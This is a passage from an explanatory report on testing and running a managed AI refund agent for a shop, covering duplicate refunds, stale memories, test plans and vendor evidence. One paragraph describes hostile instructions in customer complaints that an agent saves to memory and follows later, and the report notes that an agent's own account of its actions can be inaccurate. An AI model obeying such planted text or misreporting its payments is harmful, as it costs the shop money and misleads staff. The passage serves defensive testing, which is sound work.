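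The agent's instructions can help a little. Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform every action exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could have resolved, mostly because of the weaker models. The sentence adds a few tokens and belongs in the refund agent's instructions, alongside the key.

### Errors that stay in memory

If an agent saves something false, the error can affect every later step or session that reads it, whereas an error in a stateless call affects only one request.

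Suppose the agent learns in September that the lid for the $140 grinder is out of stock, and saves this as a fact. The lids arrive in October, but the agent keeps refunding $140 for broken lids instead of sending a $12 replacement. With five such complaints a week, the shop spends $5,120 more than it needed to over eight weeks. The payment tool doesn't stop these refunds, because each one matches an order and stays below the limit. The shop can reduce the risk by saving a date and source with each fact, and having the agent check anything that changes, such as stock, prices and policies, in the original system each time.

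A mistaken summary does similar damage within one session. After compaction, the model reads the shortened history at every remaining step, so a retry starts from the same error. Chen and colleagues note that summarising or discarding intermediate state carries some risk to correctness. When a summary is suspect, it is often safest to start a new session from the shop's own records of orders, approvals and payments. This also removes the earlier mistakes that cause self-conditioning.

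The most serious case is hostile text. A complaint can contain sentences that look like instructions or a note from staff, and an agent that saves them as a memory may follow them weeks later while it is helping someone else. By then, the original session may be gone and the memory looks like something the agent learned in the ordinary way. Several precautions limit the damage:

- Let the agent save only particular kinds of facts, and require a person's review before text from customers can affect other sessions.
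- Store the session identifier with every memory, so that staff can find and delete everything that came from one source.
- Never let a memory grant permission. A saved note that the manager has approved all refunds should make no difference to the payment tool, which looks for an approval number.

The retry studies don't measure any of these memory problems. Li gave each harness run an empty home directory so nothing could carry over, and Liu and colleagues tested one decision at a time. AWS has published no error rates for the "persistent memory" it advertises. A team that turns on long-term memory in Bedrock Managed Agents therefore has to test it separately, ideally by running the same cases with memory on and off.

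### A test plan for the refund agent

The shop can start with 50 old complaints for which staff know the right outcome, and a payment tool that records requests but pays nobody. Someone should check the expected outcomes first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer service benchmark because earlier work had found errors in them. With only the clean tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

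Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on that benchmark and on a set of general assistant tasks, running each task five times. Models that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. An agent with a 90% chance of handling a complaint correctly will succeed in all five runs only 59% of the time. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on every complaint scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of complaints and always fails on the rest scores 1, although both have the same overall success rate. The shop would much prefer the second agent, because staff can learn which complaints not to give it.

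Repeated runs also need to include the things that go wrong during a real job:

| Test | In the refund job | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Run each complaint five times, and reword some of them | Reach the same outcome each time |
| Lost confirmation | Record the payment, then drop the response and stop the session | Find the payment and not send another |
| Late payment | Time out, then record the payment 90 seconds later | End with exactly one refund |
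| Overnight wait | Leave the session idle long enough for its machine to shut down | Continue with the right files and approval |
| Changed data | Refund one customer by phone while the agent waits | Notice and skip that refund |
| Denied permission | Remove access to orders, or let an approval expire | Stop and report the problem |
| False memory | Save an outdated fact about a product | Check the current record |
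| Lost condition | Start a session with a summary that leaves out the manager's gift card condition | Fail to pay, because the payment tool checks the condition |

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models handled technical faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in how a request was phrased. The models' most common rule violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund, which is the kind of error this shop needs to avoid.

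The shop can adapt the late payment test from Li's work. Passing with one model doesn't mean another will pass, since the duplicate rate for late requests was 25% with GPT-6 Astra and 65% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The shop should rerun the test whenever it changes the model and after every harness update it hears about.

Running fifty complaints five times each gives 250 results. If none contains a wrong payment, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as about 1.2%, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a wrong payment. At ten GPT-6 Astra calls per run, these would cost about $1,500 with caching. The rule assumes that runs are independent, but five attempts at the same complaint aren't, so the shop should add more complaints before it adds more repetitions.

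### Comparing it with something simpler

The same complaints should go through a simpler system, such as ordinary code that calls a model once to classify the complaint and once to write the reply, and passes anything unusual to staff. Running the same model in a minimal agent loop is also worthwhile, because a large harness can be expensive. In Li's study, an episode in Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 in the minimal loop. If all of these were uncached input to GPT-6 Astra, they would cost $1.68 and $0.13. Caching would narrow the gap. Li's tasks were also fairly short, so the study was a weak test of whether the larger harness does better on long work.

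Four measures are enough for a decision: completed tasks, wrong actions, human interventions and cost per completed task. Planned approvals for refunds above $200 don't count as interventions, since they are part of the job. In this invented example, each system handles 200 complaints and an intervention takes five minutes of staff time, worth $2.50:

| Measure | Managed agent | Ordinary code with two model calls |
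|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 180 | 150 |
| Wrong payments | 2 | 0 |
| Human interventions | 30 | 50 |
| Model and compute cost | $120 | $10 |
| Staff cost | $75 | $125 |
| Cost per completed task | $1.08 | $0.90 |

The agent completes more tasks, but the simpler system is slightly cheaper. If an intervention took ten minutes, the agent would be cheaper, at $1.50 against $1.73. At the original staff cost, the agent's cost rises from $1.08 to $2.64 if the two wrong payments cost $140 each and the shop can't recover them. With results like these, the shop should work on the payment errors before it tries to save tokens.

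A test should count wrong actions from the payment tool's records, because the agent's own report is unreliable. The count should include duplicate refunds that someone later reverses. AWS's standard monitoring is too general for this. According to the AgentCore FAQs, its dashboards show session counts, response times, token use and error rates. A duplicate refund would appear there as two successful calls.

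A low number of interventions isn't always good. When Li's services offered no way to look up a result, the strongest models escalated to a person in 87% of cases, and only 13% of episodes had a duplicate. When a lookup was available but its results lagged, the models relied on it and produced duplicates in 31% of episodes. The shop should record separately whether each request for help was justified, or it may reward an agent for guessing.

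Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. For the refund agent, it would be sensible to require that it makes no duplicate payments in any interruption test and costs less per completed task than the simpler system. It could then start by proposing refunds for staff to pay, and later pay small ones itself up to a low daily limit.

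### The evidence for Bedrock Managed Agents

Neither AWS nor OpenAI has published results of this kind for the service. The product page has one testimonial, from Joe Inzerillo of Salesforce, who calls the service "a really exciting step forward in agent infrastructure". He describes what customers of both companies can build, but gives no completion rate, cost or number of agents, and doesn't say whether Salesforce runs its own agents on the service. Public support from a large partner isn't evidence that the service works reliably.

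The customer examples from re:Invent are about other products. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase uses OpenAI's security models on Bedrock to test its own defences, and that AWS engineers use Codex to build internal tools. OpenAI's claim about fast growth on Bedrock is also about models. These examples suggest that large companies trust Bedrock to serve OpenAI's models, but they don't show whether a managed agent can wait overnight and then pay the right people.

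Li's Codex tests are the closest independent measurement, but they used the public command-line version with simulated services. Ciridae's testimonial for OpenAI's Agents API is much weaker evidence. More general research gives some reason for caution, since Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases up to mid-2026, although accuracy rose much more. Their score depends on how they weighted its parts, and they used only one harness per benchmark, so a better harness could improve the results. AWS and OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing results from repeated runs of the same tasks in the managed service and in a simple loop.

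The public record on outages is thin too. outages.live's *AWS* (2026), an entry on a third-party outage tracker, lists API errors and failed launches in AWS's Tokyo region on 11 November and, four days later, connection problems in Northern Virginia that also affected the service many companies use to sign their staff in to AWS. Neither notice mentions Bedrock, so it isn't clear whether any managed agents stopped. The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft* reports that in early 2025 Bedrock customers got repeated errors and sometimes waited weeks for computing capacity. Those problems came before AWS rebuilt the system and more than a year before the managed service existed, so they are weak evidence about how the service runs now.

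A regional failure could still stop the refund agent halfway through its payments, and a sign-in failure could keep staff from viewing the session. The shop should keep a copy of its list of started, paid and unknown refunds outside the agent's region. Staff could then finish urgent refunds by hand and mark them as paid before the agent resumes.

### Who to call when something breaks

Customers go to AWS first, and AWS brings in OpenAI when it needs help with a bug. In the April interview, Stratechery suggested that AWS was ultimately responsible for agents in production, and Garman agreed. This gives customers one place to call but may slow repairs to the harness, which OpenAI built and AWS runs. Neither Garman nor the product page gave response times.

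Many failures won't be either company's responsibility. If the payment tool creates a new key for every attempt, the shop has to fix the tool. Only the payment provider can confirm whether a missing refund went through. Before calling AWS, the shop should collect the session identifier, the region, the time of the last successful step and the payment tool's log. These make it easier to tell whether the fault is in the agent service or the shop's own software.

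Staff also need a way to stop payments without waiting for support. The simplest is a switch in the payment tool that rejects every new payment request but still allows lookups. The agent can then keep reading orders while someone works out which customers have already received their money.
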